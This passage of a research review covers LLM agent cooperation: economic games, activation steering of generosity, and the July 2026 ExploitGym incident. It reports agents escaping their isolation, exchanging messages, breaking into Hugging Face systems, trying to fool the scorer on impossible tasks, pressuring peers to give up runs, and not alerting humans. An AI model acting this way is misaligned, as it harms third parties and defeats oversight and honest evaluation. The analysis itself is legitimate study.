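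The rule works less well for the other models. GPT-5-mini, which the automation test had classified as withholding, gained more from the protocol than from the bonus. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini, the two worst at asking and submitting, improved with the protocol but still completed only 37% and 10% of the maximum.

Neither remedy isolates a single cause. The protocol includes instructions both to ask and to send, so it can overcome reluctance as well as confusion. The bonus rewards sending, but it also signals that sending is welcome and harmless. Even when each answer earned it money, o3 answered only 68.6% of requests. An agent that cared only about its own revenue would have answered nearly all of them, so o3 must also have been bargaining, competing or making mistakes.

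Most models completed more tasks when the scores were hidden, as would be expected if agents were trying to beat one another. But the change removed three kinds of information at once, so the improvement may have another cause. For instance, agents that no longer see their earlier notes may stop following a bad plan from a previous round.

### Knowing the right move and not making it

An agent can act against what it correctly reports even when it has no partner to compete with. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang et al., 2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, in a small grid where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then chose to walk into it.

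The researchers also estimated what the model knew from its internal activity, and how much it valued each position from its past moves. They then calculated how much value each move lost compared with the best move given that knowledge. The average loss was 0.47 when the model had to move immediately and 0.27 after it had reasoned. Reasoning seems to have brought the model's actions closer to its knowledge, but the estimate is rough because the inferred values predicted only 29% of new moves without reasoning and 45% with it. Guessing among four moves would get 25%.

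*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models that answer questions about joint planning well also tend to play coordination games well. It attributes failures in those games to poor planning and a poor grasp of the partner's view, rather than to a gap between reasoning and action. An agent that walks into a wall it knows is there does show such a gap. Either kind of failure could keep an agent from carrying out a promise to help.

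### Changing generosity inside a model

In the experiments so far, researchers inferred a model's tendencies from its words and choices. Zhang and colleagues instead changed the internal activity that produces those choices. They started from the dictator-game prompts described earlier. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave away 49.1% when given the generous role and 22.1% when given the selfish one.

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers in which many signals overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites such a list as a combination of a few items, called features, from a very large dictionary. People can often recognize a theme in a feature. For example, one feature in this study made the model more likely to produce "split" and "50".

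Zhang and colleagues looked for features whose link to the generous or selfish persona stayed consistent across nine versions of the prompt pair. They selected 2,048, about 0.024% of those available. They then sorted the features by whether they were more active during quick judgements, such as whether a film review is positive, or during multi-step problems, such as school mathematics.

To test whether the features affected giving, the researchers kept the generous prompt but replaced some features' values with those from the selfish prompt. Replacing the 328 features linked to multi-step problems lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points, over a third of the 27-point difference between the two prompts. Replacing the 327 linked to quick judgements lowered it by 1.0 point, and replacing an equally large random set of unclassified features lowered it by 0.6. The reverse swap, under the selfish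 prompt, raised giving.

The researchers also combined the two groups of features into a single steering direction, which they could add to or subtract from the model's activity without assigning a persona. In a trust game, the model could send money to a partner, who received triple the amount and could return some of it. The model sent 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% when steered towards generosity and 2.8% when steered away from it. Contributions in a public goods game also rose and fell as expected. Answers to three reasoning puzzles barely changed, so steering didn't simply make the model prefer larger numbers.

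These features affect how much this model gives, but they may reflect a preference for equal shares more than concern for others. Steering towards generosity increased giving even when the recipient got only a quarter of each unit given. If the model gives 50 of its 100 units on those terms, the total falls to 62.5. In the ultimatum game, where a player can reject an offer and leave both with nothing, the same steering raised the smallest offer the model would accept. That fits a preference for equal shares better than generosity, since a generous player would accept smaller offers.

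The result doesn't show how agents behave in groups, because the model gave a single number to an imaginary partner, with no messages, promises or later rounds. The study therefore can't show whether the same features are active when a model calls itself generous, or affect whether it keeps a promise. It also covers only one small model, and a larger one may represent generosity differently.

### Separating talk from conduct

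Steering can change what a model says and what it does by different amounts. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, built a similar steering direction for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B from its answers to 50 moral dilemmas. Steering with it raised the model's average gift in a dictator game from $15 to as much as $55. In a game where the model had caused its partner to lose $100, strong steering tripled the score another model gave its answers for sounding altruistic, but raised the compensation it offered by only half.

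In a trust game with a partner who had previously betrayed it, a model steered towards forgiveness sounded more forgiving but sent less money, often around $30, and described this as a careful step towards rebuilding trust. So what makes this model sound forgiving is at least partly separate from what makes it take a risk on its partner. Very strong steering also made the text less coherent, so some of the mismatch at the extremes may come from damage caused by the method.

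Training can have a similar effect. In *The Personality Illusion*, open models described themselves as more agreeable and less neurotic after they were trained to follow instructions. But in COOPSHIFT, small open models volunteered less after such training. The two studies used different tests, and some of the volunteering that disappeared had been wasteful, but together they suggest that training can make models sound more agreeable without making them more willing to accept a personal loss.

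A persona can also change how a model describes itself without much changing what it does. *The Personality Illusion* reports that an instruction to be agreeable greatly increased models' self-rated agreeableness but hardly affected how often they gave in to a user's opinion. By contrast, the word "selfish" cut giving by more than half in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. The effects may differ because it is clearer how a selfish model should divide money than whether an agreeable one should change its answer to a moral dilemma.

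More direct evidence comes from models that misbehave because developers fine-tuned them (trained them further) on a narrow set of examples. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) finds that such a model's self-description can differ from its behaviour, depending on the subject of the fine-tuning. People's stated values can also be a weak match for the ones they apply. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared the values that ten models and 55 people claimed with the ones they applied to everyday dilemmas. The correlation was 0.3 for the models and 0.4 for the people.

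### When helping has a cost

Of the four causes, researchers have tested wording most thoroughly in games where helping is costly. For example, one added sentence could change Rehm's votes on removing a group member. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) varied the language, personalities and stakes in a prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) describes an extension of FAIRGAME with the same two games, in which wording could matter as much as the choice of model. Questionnaires and games use different prompts, so differences in wording could produce a gap between their results. Wording can't by itself explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro shared freely and o3 bargained, because both received the same instructions.

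There is some evidence that agents also fail to act on their plans when helping is costly. In the collective-risk game, several models identified the better plan but didn't follow it. They gave too much, so following the plan would have reduced their contributions. Nobody has yet automated one side of a costly exchange to see how much of the remaining gap comes from inability.

It is harder to judge whether agents favour their own score without being told to, because in many of the costly games, including those in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, they were told to maximize their own payoff. The free-sharing task had no such instruction, and o3 shows the clearest signs of favouring its own score there, but the task can't measure how large a loss a model would accept. Charging the sender for each piece would make that possible. At $1,000 a piece, a task that needed four pieces from others would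 cost the senders $4,000 and still earn $10,000. Agents would keep sending if they followed the instruction to share and stop if they favoured their own revenue.

Models may learn to describe themselves separately from learning to act, but this explanation is the least tested in situations where helping others means a personal loss. The evidence for it comes mainly from advice, personality questionnaires and one-off games with imaginary partners. A proper test would record a model's self-description, its promises and its choices in the same game, where helping means a personal loss, then repeat the measurements after training that targeted only one of the three.

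## Why did some agents give up their own test runs for others in July 2026?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers decided how much an agent would lose by helping. In July 2026, some agents gave up their own test runs for others in a setting that nobody had designed to study this. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills in which each agent had its own task, computing budget and score. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over five days. About 700 of them also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

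Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. In their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

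### What the agents gave up

Many of the tasks were impossible. In an August 2026 technical report, OpenAI states that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Agents with impossible tasks tried to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could still get a passing score. Some ways of doing this could ruin the run of the agent that tried them.

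Wijk and colleagues call these attempts "self-risking experiments". An agent that ran one could lose its remaining budget and its chance of a passing score. In some experiments, the other agents received the result only after the agent that ran the experiment had submitted its work and shut down, so that agent could not use the result itself.

The investigators give no total number of sacrifices. They follow six agents closely enough to show what each decided.

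| Agent | Budget left | Believed its score was already lost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53927 | Small | Not reported | Ran the experiment, and its run ended right afterwards |
| URI23816B | Probably small | Not reported | Ran the experiment and gave the group one new detail |
| EARLY (name partly redacted) | Very large | Yes | Agreed, but the outcome is unknown |
| MARB | Not reported | Yes | Decided to go ahead |
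| KAM1196A | Enough to ask for two more hours | Yes | Hesitated, then apparently went ahead |
| 49903 | Nearly used up | Apparently not | Backed out minutes before submitting |

The evidence about the other volunteers is thinner. On the evening of July 9, one agent warned the others to stop a risky experiment because the volunteers had gone silent. Seven agents had stopped running in the previous five minutes, more than in any other five-minute interval in the surrounding 16 hours. The investigators didn't confirm that the experiment made them stop.

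Nobody can calculate a sacrifice rate from these cases, because nobody has counted the agents that refused or that never received a request.

### From volunteers to recruits

On July 9, agent 49903 proposed an experiment that would help only agents other than the one running it. The first volunteers were several agents near the end of their budgets, and they needed little persuasion to try it. In the investigators' paraphrase, one of them wrote that this would be altruistic because it would not see the result.

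Recruitment later became organized. One coordinating agent sent out hundreds of assignments and appointed some long-running agents as recruiters to look for agents with little budget left. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

Some recruits were warned about the sacrifice, while others were pressured to make it. MARB was allowed to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath", a video-game term for a death that can't be undone. EARLY worried about wasting its large budget, and other agents told it to sacrifice its run immediately. It concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

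KAM1196A promised to take part, writing "We should obey collective", but then asked for a two-hour delay. A recruiter replied that KAM1196A had no score left to lose, that the result "saves hundreds" and that it should keep its promise. KAM1196A wrote that its gut was against throwing away the remaining budget, "Yet continuity and fairness says go".

It is easy to read human feelings into such lines. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack* (2026), objects to press coverage saying that the agents "sacrificed themselves" and would prefer the dry style of an accident report. This report defines a sacrifice only by who gains and who loses, so the word implies nothing about feelings.

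The quotations may also not be typical. OpenAI allowed the investigators to publish only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to find examples in about 1,300 very long transcripts, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing.

### How large was the loss?

The agents called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen the answer to its task in a way they expected the scorer to reject. They assumed that a poisoned agent would fail whatever it did next. So when a poisoned agent gave up its run to help others, it thought it was losing only its remaining budget, which was worth little without a chance to score.

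Cotra made a similar point in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Ajeya Cotra* (2026). She said that recruits typically had only a small budget left, which made taking part more rational. EARLY was an exception, with a large budget, but it believed it was poisoned.

That belief was wrong, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent had found its answer. A poisoned agent could have passed by submitting the answer it had seen, so it lost much more than it realized by giving up its run. In KAM1196A's case, the recruiter even asked for a deliberately wrong answer, according to the investigators' reconstruction of the message.

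The group gained little from these sacrifices. Within hours of making contact, the agents had answers that would have passed, but they spent the following days trying to get around a check that didn't exist. The main result of 53927's experiment was a warning not to repeat it. These agents gave up something for a benefit the group didn't need, much like the models that kept contributing to a collective-risk pool when there was no risk.

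Agent 49903 was the only one in the table that seems to have believed it still had a score to lose, and it refused. It put the risk to its own run at perhaps more than 20% and the chance that the experiment would matter at less than 5%.

By those figures, the experiment could still have been worthwhile for the group. If it had a 5% chance of rescuing each of the other agents, it would on average have saved more runs than it risked if there were more than four of them (0.05 × 4 = 0.2). At least 76 agents posted within six hours of the first message. This rough calculation suggests that 49903 gave its own score much more weight than anyone else's.

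### A bargain that nobody can repay

A selfish agent can have a reason to accept a sacrifice if everyone agrees to it before knowing who will make it. King (2026) applies this argument to the July agents in *Self sacrifice in an AI agent swarm is individually rational*.

Suppose 100 agents each have a 10% chance of passing, and if one gives up its run, the others learn something that raises their chances to 15%. If a lottery decides which agent that is, each has a 14.85% chance of passing (99% of 15%) before the draw, so even a selfish agent should want to take part. But once an agent has been picked, going through with the sacrifice cuts its chance from 10% to zero.

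King argues that a rational agent would commit itself in advance, and should behave as if it had done so even when there was no lottery. If this is right, agents should give up their runs whenever such a bargain would have benefited them beforehand, even if they still have a score to lose. A selfish agent would have no reason to make the bargain with agents that wouldn't keep their side of it.

Ordinary exchange, in which an agent helps now to get help later, can't explain why agents gave up their runs, because the others can't repay an agent whose run has ended. A commenter on King's post points out that the agents also had no way to enforce a commitment and no reason to expect another round. Wijk and colleagues found very few explicit trades, and most agents shared information with no clear benefit for their own task.

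In King's version, the agent doesn't need to be repaid later, because its reward was a good chance of being among the lottery's winners. But something still has to make the agent keep the bargain after it loses.

King first suggested that training could produce this behaviour. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good results, which makes the behaviour that led to them more common. A tendency to keep such bargains could spread if it raised scores on average.

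Commenters pointed out that if one of three agents gives up its run for the other two, those two earn the rewards, so training reinforces what they did rather than the sacrifice. One reply was that the tendency to sacrifice could still spread if agents helped only others that shared it. Another commenter, jessicata, argued that many common training methods lead models to consider only what their own choice will cause, and that an agent that reasons this way will refuse to give up its run once the lottery has picked it. King accepted the point in a later edit and now finds the sacrifices "a bit mysterious".

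Other evidence counts against the argument. Agent 49903 refused when it had something to lose, as a selfish agent with no binding commitment would. In Rehm's simulated lake, agents were much less willing to approve a law removing a member at a later date when the ballot named them as that member. An agent that reasoned as King describes would have voted the same way both times. However, Rehm's agents were different models, and a vote in a game may be a poor guide to what an agent does in a long run of real work.

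A commenter on King's post proposes a direct test. An outsider rolls a die and offers to do the group a favour on a 1 to 5, but only if it predicts that the group would do it a favour in return on a 6. If a 6 comes up, agents that keep this kind of bargain will do the favour, while agents that care about one another but consider only the consequences of their choice will not, because the chance of a reward has passed.

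### A habit from shared rewards

*Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests a different explanation, that OpenAI trained the model in teams and gave every member the team's total score.

Suppose five agents each have a 20% chance of answering correctly, so the team's expected score is 1 point. If one agent gives up its own answer to run an experiment that raises the other four agents' chances to 40%, the team's expected score rises to 1.6.

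| Reward rule | Volunteer's expected reward if it answers | If it runs the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent gets its own score | 0.2 | 0 |
| Each agent gets the team's total | 1.0 | 1.6 |

For an agent trained under the second rule, giving up the answer becomes a sacrifice only when the agent takes an individual test, where the habit no longer benefits it. If this explanation is right, agents should give up more when they expect the group to gain more, and models that never trained for a shared reward should do this less. The post cites Anthropic's report of August 13, 2026 that its own agents did not cooperate as smoothly.

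OpenAI's account supports part of the explanation. The company trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool improvised other ways to communicate, and OpenAI believes this behavior developed from the training with the official tool.

The post's claim of a shared reward is an inference, based partly on older OpenAI systems. One of these, which played the video game Dota 2, had a setting called "team spirit" that controlled how much each player's reward depended on the team's average. One commenter replied that companies typically reward a language model for its own answers.

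The author also considers whether agents could have learned to sacrifice themselves while working as subagents, which are helpers that a main agent starts and directs. The author rejects this explanation because a subagent that submits no answer has no score to give up.

### Benefit or pressure?

A commenter on that post thinks the author dismissed subagents too quickly. If developers reward a subagent for the main agent's success, it may learn to follow whatever instructions it finds in its surroundings, without considering the group's interest. The commenter compares this to ants, which follow scent trails without knowing what the colony needs and can be misled by parasites. This explanation only works if OpenAI rewards subagents this way. Some published training systems do, but at least one does not.

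If agents give up their runs out of concern for the group, they should be more willing to do so when they estimate a larger benefit to the group. If they do it out of obedience, they should be more willing when the instructions are more numerous and forceful.

There is evidence for both predictions. The first volunteers came forward before the recruiters started work, and 49903 decided by comparing benefits and risks, which fits the first prediction. The later experiments relied on assignments, explicit permission and reminders of promises, which fits the second. KAM1196A's notes fit both, since it wrote about obeying the collective when it promised to give up its run and about the value to others when it decided to keep that promise.

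We can't tell from these cases whether the agents responded to pressure or to the value of the experiment, because the recruiters' messages combined the two. In one message, a recruiter pressed KAM1196A to keep its word and also claimed that the result would save hundreds. A controlled test could put heavy pressure on some agents to run an experiment of little value, and tell others about a very valuable one without pressing them.

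The investigators' count of motives also doesn't establish why some agents gave up their own runs. They had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the Hugging Face intrusion during its busiest hour. It classified 25 as following a direct assignment or division of labour, 21 as wanting to help peers, and 97 as wanting information about the scorer, with some agents counted under more than one motive. These agents were joining a shared project, and most weren't deciding whether to end their own runs.

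### Members of a swarm, or imitations of people?

An agent may also give up its run because it sees itself as part of a larger whole. *When Models Identify as a Swarm* (2026), written before the investigators published their findings, notes that some of the agents called their group a "swarm". The paper suggests that this identity could have spread through the messages. As more agents addressed one another as members, others would have started to think of themselves that way and put the group first.

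If this explanation is right, the agents' language should have become more collective over time, and the agents that used such language should have deferred more to the group. The author proposed checking the transcripts for both patterns.

The quotations only partly support the idea that the agents identified with the group. EARLY and KAM1196A both weighed their own prospects against the value to the others, whereas an agent that identified completely with the group would have had no conflict. A weaker sense of membership could still have influenced a close decision.

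A commenter on King's post attributes the behaviour to pretraining, when a model learns to predict mostly human-written text. The model may learn to imitate self-sacrificing characters in that text, and later training may favour them. If so, appeals to fairness or comradeship should work better than just stating the benefits. KAM1196A's mention of fairness fits this idea. But models from every major developer learn from human writing, so imitation alone can't explain why OpenAI's agents would cooperate more readily than Anthropic's.

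Learned collaboration has the most independent support of the five explanations, because OpenAI found signs of it in training. Those signs don't show that the agents had learned to accept a loss. Most of the documented recruits believed they had little or nothing to lose, so even a weak influence from any of the five could have been enough. Agents with a good chance of passing and plenty of budget left would provide a much better test, but recruiters mostly looked for agents with little budget left.

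### Loyalty to the wrong goal

The agents that gave up their runs were helping the group get passing scores on tasks the agents had not solved. Their developers had ruled this out by telling each agent to use only a specified method. Success would have increased the group's welfare, but the test would no longer have measured what the agents could do, which was its purpose.

Many agents recognized that they were acting outside the task. But the investigators searched the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did so. Agent 49903 refused because it was protecting its own score, not on principle.

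Agents sometimes held back out of deference to the group. One agent asked the others for permission to email an outsider for access to data. It dropped the plan after another agent vetoed it as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get around security.

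## What makes agents more willing to bear a loss?

The July 2026 test wasn't designed to make agents give up their runs, but other researchers have deliberately tried to raise cooperation, usually by changing what an agent gains from it. If a payment makes a losing action profitable, an agent that takes that action accepts no loss, so its choice isn't evidence that it is willing to bear one.

Two of the studies in this section use the same prisoner's dilemma, so their results are easy to compare. If both players cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Whatever the partner does, cooperating lowers a player's own score by 1 point and raises the partner's by 2.

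Suppose a player loses one point by cooperating, and an operator then awards 1.5 points for each act of cooperation. A selfish player now gains half a point by cooperating, so it no longer has to accept a loss. If the operator instead adds a sentence praising generosity, the points stay the same, so a player that starts to cooperate has become more willing to lose a point. By this standard, the bonus for sharing information in the imaginary company changed the payoffs, while the sharing protocol mostly clarified the task.

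Information about the partner can also raise cooperation by changing what the agent expects its partner to do. The points and the agent's goal stay the same.

### A partner that reasons the same way

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, the prompt told each of nine models to maximize its own points and gave a score from 0% to 100% for how similarly the two players reason. The researchers collected ten answers per model at each score.

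As in the calculation for Li and Shirado's game, let *s* be the chance that the partner makes the same choice because it reasons the same way. An agent that cooperates here loses 1 point and gets back 2*s* points on average, so it gains overall when *s* is above 50%. In general, the threshold in these games is the agent's loss from cooperating divided by the benefit to its partner. The researchers also tried two games with the same loss and a larger benefit.

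| Payoff when both cooperate | Cost of cooperating | Benefit to partner | Cooperating pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 each | 1 | 2 | 50% similarity |
| 5 each | 1 | 5 | 20% similarity |
| 10 each | 1 | 10 | 10% similarity |

Six of the nine models roughly followed the calculation in the standard game: Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. They always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. The researchers retested Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma with the larger benefits, and all three nearly always cooperated from 10–30% similarity upwards. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or by 10, which leaves the threshold at 50%, made no real difference.

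The other three models behaved differently. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every similarity score, and GPT-4o sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but its cooperation rate fell back to zero as similarity rose further. In one answer at 100% similarity, Claude reasoned that both players would see that defecting was better whatever the other player did, so both would defect.

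Claude compared the two actions while treating the partner's choice as fixed. The models that cooperated treated their own choice as evidence of what the partner would do. Philosophers call these approaches causal and evidential decision theory and disagree about which is rational, so Claude's answer isn't simply a mistake.

The calculation predicted behaviour less well in a three-player public goods game. Each contributed point becomes 1.5 points, split equally among the players, so a giver loses half a point. If each of the other two follows with probability *s*, the giver gets back another *s* points on average, so the threshold is again 50%. But only Gemini contributed at high rates when *s* was above 50%. DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, and Claude never contributed.

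The researchers point out that at 50% similarity, both partners follow only a quarter of the time. That shouldn't matter to a player that maximizes its average score, because each follower adds the same half point whether or not the other one follows. The models may have misjudged the average or been avoiding risk.

Some models also responded to how the score was labeled. When the prompt reported the players' difference instead of their similarity, Gemma cooperated only at 0% difference, although the numbers carried the same information. When the prompt based the similarity score on random dice rolls or coin tosses, Gemini and Claude still cooperated at high scores. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored these random scores but sometimes cooperated when the score reached 100%.

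The outcome can therefore depend on where the score comes from. The researchers calculated real similarity scores for pairs of models and let the pairs play. The pairs achieved about 72% of the gain from full cooperation over mutual defection when the scores were based on a personality test or moral dilemmas, but 2% when they were based on a difficult exam, on which the models' answers often differed.

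An agent that cooperates for this reason expects to end up ahead, so by its own estimate it is not making a sacrifice. The agents' written reasoning supports this interpretation. In another model's classification of that reasoning, the agent's own payoff was an important consideration at every similarity level, and concern for the combined payoff was mostly absent. Other research that the paper cites found that cooperation depends on whether agents expect to share the same reasoning, not on shared identity, so the effect does not seem to be loyalty to one's own model family.

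### Watching others give

The experiments in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* come closer to changing agents' willingness to bear a loss. Eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names spent ten rounds dividing points among one another. Each agent then split ten points among itself, a member of its own group and a member of the other group. The agent lost every point it gave away, and because each decision was a separate call to the model, giving points away could not earn it anything in later decisions.

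Agents gave up more points when the prompt included the earlier rounds. They kept between 0 and 2.8 of their ten points, compared with between 3.4 and 8.7, depending on the model, when the prompt left those rounds out. This held for all but two of the fifteen OpenAI models in the study, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-6 Astra. The payoffs were the same in both conditions, so the record of past rounds caused the difference.

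The author attributes this to agents picking up a norm of generosity from the record. The agents may be doing little more than imitating, since the record consists of points going to other agents. The gifts also left the total number of points unchanged, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents would give up more when the group gains more.

Agents closely copied the behaviour they saw in scripted records. When the record showed each group favouring itself, agents favoured their own group. When it showed their own group favouring the other one, agents in all fifteen models did the same. GPT-6 Astra had split its gifts evenly in nearly every live game, but it favoured its own group by 5.6 points after seeing a scripted record of favouritism. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards the other group but mostly did not copy favouritism towards its own.

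An individual's reputation could outweigh the group's. In one script, the agent's fellow member had always been stingy with it and the outsider had always been generous. The eleven stronger OpenAI models gave more to the outsider, but the four smallest still gave more to the fellow member.

Agents could also become much less willing to bear a loss. Agents running on 13 of the 15 models kept 8 or 9 of their ten points after two members of their own group had targeted them for five rounds while the rest went along. These agents didn't return to normal on their own.

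The most effective remedy was for the rest of the group to reprimand the offenders publicly. Fifteen rounds later, agents running GPT-5.6 Terra gave a fellow member 9.3 points more than an outsider, so they must have given away at least 9.3 of their ten points. The difference was 6.9 points when the offenders had returned the points, 6.1 when they had apologized and 2.3 when nobody had done anything.

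The group's attitude also affected whether agents accepted a loss to express disapproval. In 14 of the 15 models, nearly all agents gave up a point to disavow a fellow member who had cheated, although this raised nobody's score. When the rest of the group excused the cheater, the share that gave up the point fell to 44% for GPT-4.1, 42% for GPT-4o and 8% for o3.

These effects depend partly on the prompt's wording. When the prompt was in plain prose, the record no longer made GPT-4.1 mini favour its group. The author makes the strong claim about favouritism only for the nine stronger models.

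### Rules that make cooperation pay

Instead of relying on agents' generosity, a designer can change the rules. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several such changes in four social dilemmas: the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers gain by undercutting each other. They tested Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, along with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. They instructed every agent to maximize its own points.

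Without any added rule, the newer models defected nearly every time, whether or not they reasoned at length. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most games. Li and Shirado had found much more cooperation in several models without extended reasoning, but their prompt did not give the models a selfish goal.

Tewolde and colleagues then added one rule at a time:

- **Repetition.** The same agents meet again with 80% probability after each round. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gains 1 point at once. If the partner then defects for good, it costs 1 point in each later round, or 4 on average.
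- **Reputation.** Partners change every round, but each agent sees its new partner's recent record. In one version, it also sees the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- **A mediator.** Agents may hand their decision to a program whose plan is public. The program could cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does. A player that stays out then gets at most 1 point, compared with 2 for delegating.
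- **A contract.** Agents agree on payments that depend on their actions. If any player that defects must pay its partner 2 points, cooperating earns 1 point more than defecting, whatever the partner does.

The agents proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts. In the table, 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which models with higher payoffs gradually replaced the others.

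| Rule | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | not measured |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 23% | not measured |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

In the simulations of Willis and colleagues, many of the givers disappeared as agents copied those with higher payoffs. Here, the same pressure increased cooperation because the rules gave cooperators the higher payoff. Consistent with this, the agents most often justified their choices by their own payoff and by strategic stability. The rules therefore increased cooperation without making agents more willing to bear a loss.

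Cooperation weakened considerably when partners changed. An agent can punish a defector directly if they meet again, but under a reputation rule it has to rely on strangers to do so. The strangers may also misread the record, because defecting to punish somebody looks the same as defecting out of greed. Average payoffs were lower when agents could see the records of earlier partners, even though this information should help them distinguish the two motives.

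Agents were poor at rewarding cooperation under the reputation rules. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. When a partner had just defected, agents defected 80–100% of the time. By contrast, a 2001 experiment that Tewolde and colleagues cite suggests that people give more when the return comes from a third party than when it comes from the person they gave to.

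Contracts produced the highest average, but the gains varied between models. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114%, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56%. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, which meant that partners that still defected could exploit it.

### Paying agents to contribute

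Training can build the payment into an agent's reward. In *Everyone Contributes!* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026), several language models work on a task in turn, each seeing either the previous answer or all the earlier ones. The last model's answer is the group's. Every answer receives a quality score, and a better answer takes more resources to produce, for instance because it requires more text.

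Each agent's reward has four parts:

reward = − own cost + share of the final score − penalty if the group fails + bonus

The first three parts form a standard public goods game. The bonus is proportional to the agent's own score multiplied by the final score, so an agent earns more by writing a better answer.

Suppose an early agent can raise its own score by 10 points at a cost of 6, but the later agents would reach the same final score anyway. Without a bonus, the agent would lose 6, but a bonus of 1 for each point of its own score would leave it 4 ahead. In this example, the bonus rewards effort that doesn't improve the group's answer.

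In the preprint of *Everyone Contributes!*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2025) used a slightly different bonus, which depended only on the agent's own score. They proved that this bonus makes contributing the only equilibrium under certain conditions, one of which is that an agent's share of each extra point in the final score exceeds the cost of producing a point. Under that condition, the last agent profits from contributing even without a bonus, because its score is the final score, and so it faces no social dilemma.

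These agents are rewarded for contributing. The trained groups did better than single models and other cooperative methods on tests of coding, mathematics, factual knowledge and summarization, so rewarding contributions may be a useful way to organize work. But the training gives no reason to expect that an agent would contribute at a loss. The preprint's algorithm trains a policy that selects settings for each model's answer, and none of the listed steps changes the language model itself.

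Agents could still form a habit of contributing that lasts after the bonus ends, similar to the habit from team rewards that may explain the July sacrifices. To test this, researchers could remove the bonus after training, make each contribution a real loss and see whether the agents still put in the effort.

### Showing agents more of one another

Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, found that making every agent's actions visible to the others can reduce generosity instead of spreading it. Ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, played six games for 20 rounds each. By default, an agent saw its own history and an anonymous summary of the group's last result. The researchers then varied the number of links that let one agent see another's past actions, from none to all 90 possible.

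In the public goods game, group welfare was highest with no links. More links also tended to lower welfare in a version where the group had to reach a threshold, and in a game where agents choose whether to visit a venue that is pleasant only when uncrowded. In the other three games, where following other agents generally helps the group, more links tended to raise welfare or leave it unchanged.

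Ilami and Heydari explain this by imitation. Agents that see more of one another respond more strongly to what others do, so behaviour that is already common tends to spread. In a public goods game with many free riders, free riding tends to spread. This is consistent with the scripted records, where agents copied whichever they saw, generosity or favouritism.

The arrangement of the links also mattered, even with the number of links fixed at 40. In the games where welfare fell, the worst arrangement was two tight clusters joined by a bridge. The clusters seem to have let harmful behaviour take hold, whereas theories of human cooperation often predict that clusters protect givers from free riders.

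The evidence for a general rule is limited. All the agents were copies of one small model, and welfare rose and fell at several points as links increased. The difference between the two sets of games had a *p*-value of 0.05, the lowest value possible in a rank test comparing three games with three others.

### When the same agent always loses

Most of these methods rely on the cooperating agent getting something in return. The earlier choice between two plans offers no such return. Plan A gives three agents 4 points each, while plan B gives them 2, 7 and 7. The first agent picks the plan and always gets the 2 points in plan B.

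Similarity doesn't help here, because the other agents have no matching choice that would benefit the first agent. It gets 2 or 4 points however alike the agents reason. The similarity experiments covered only symmetric games, in which all players have the same options and payoffs. Selfish agents might agree to plan B before they know who will have the worst place, as in King's lottery, but the votes in Rehm's lake suggest that the loser may not keep the agreement.

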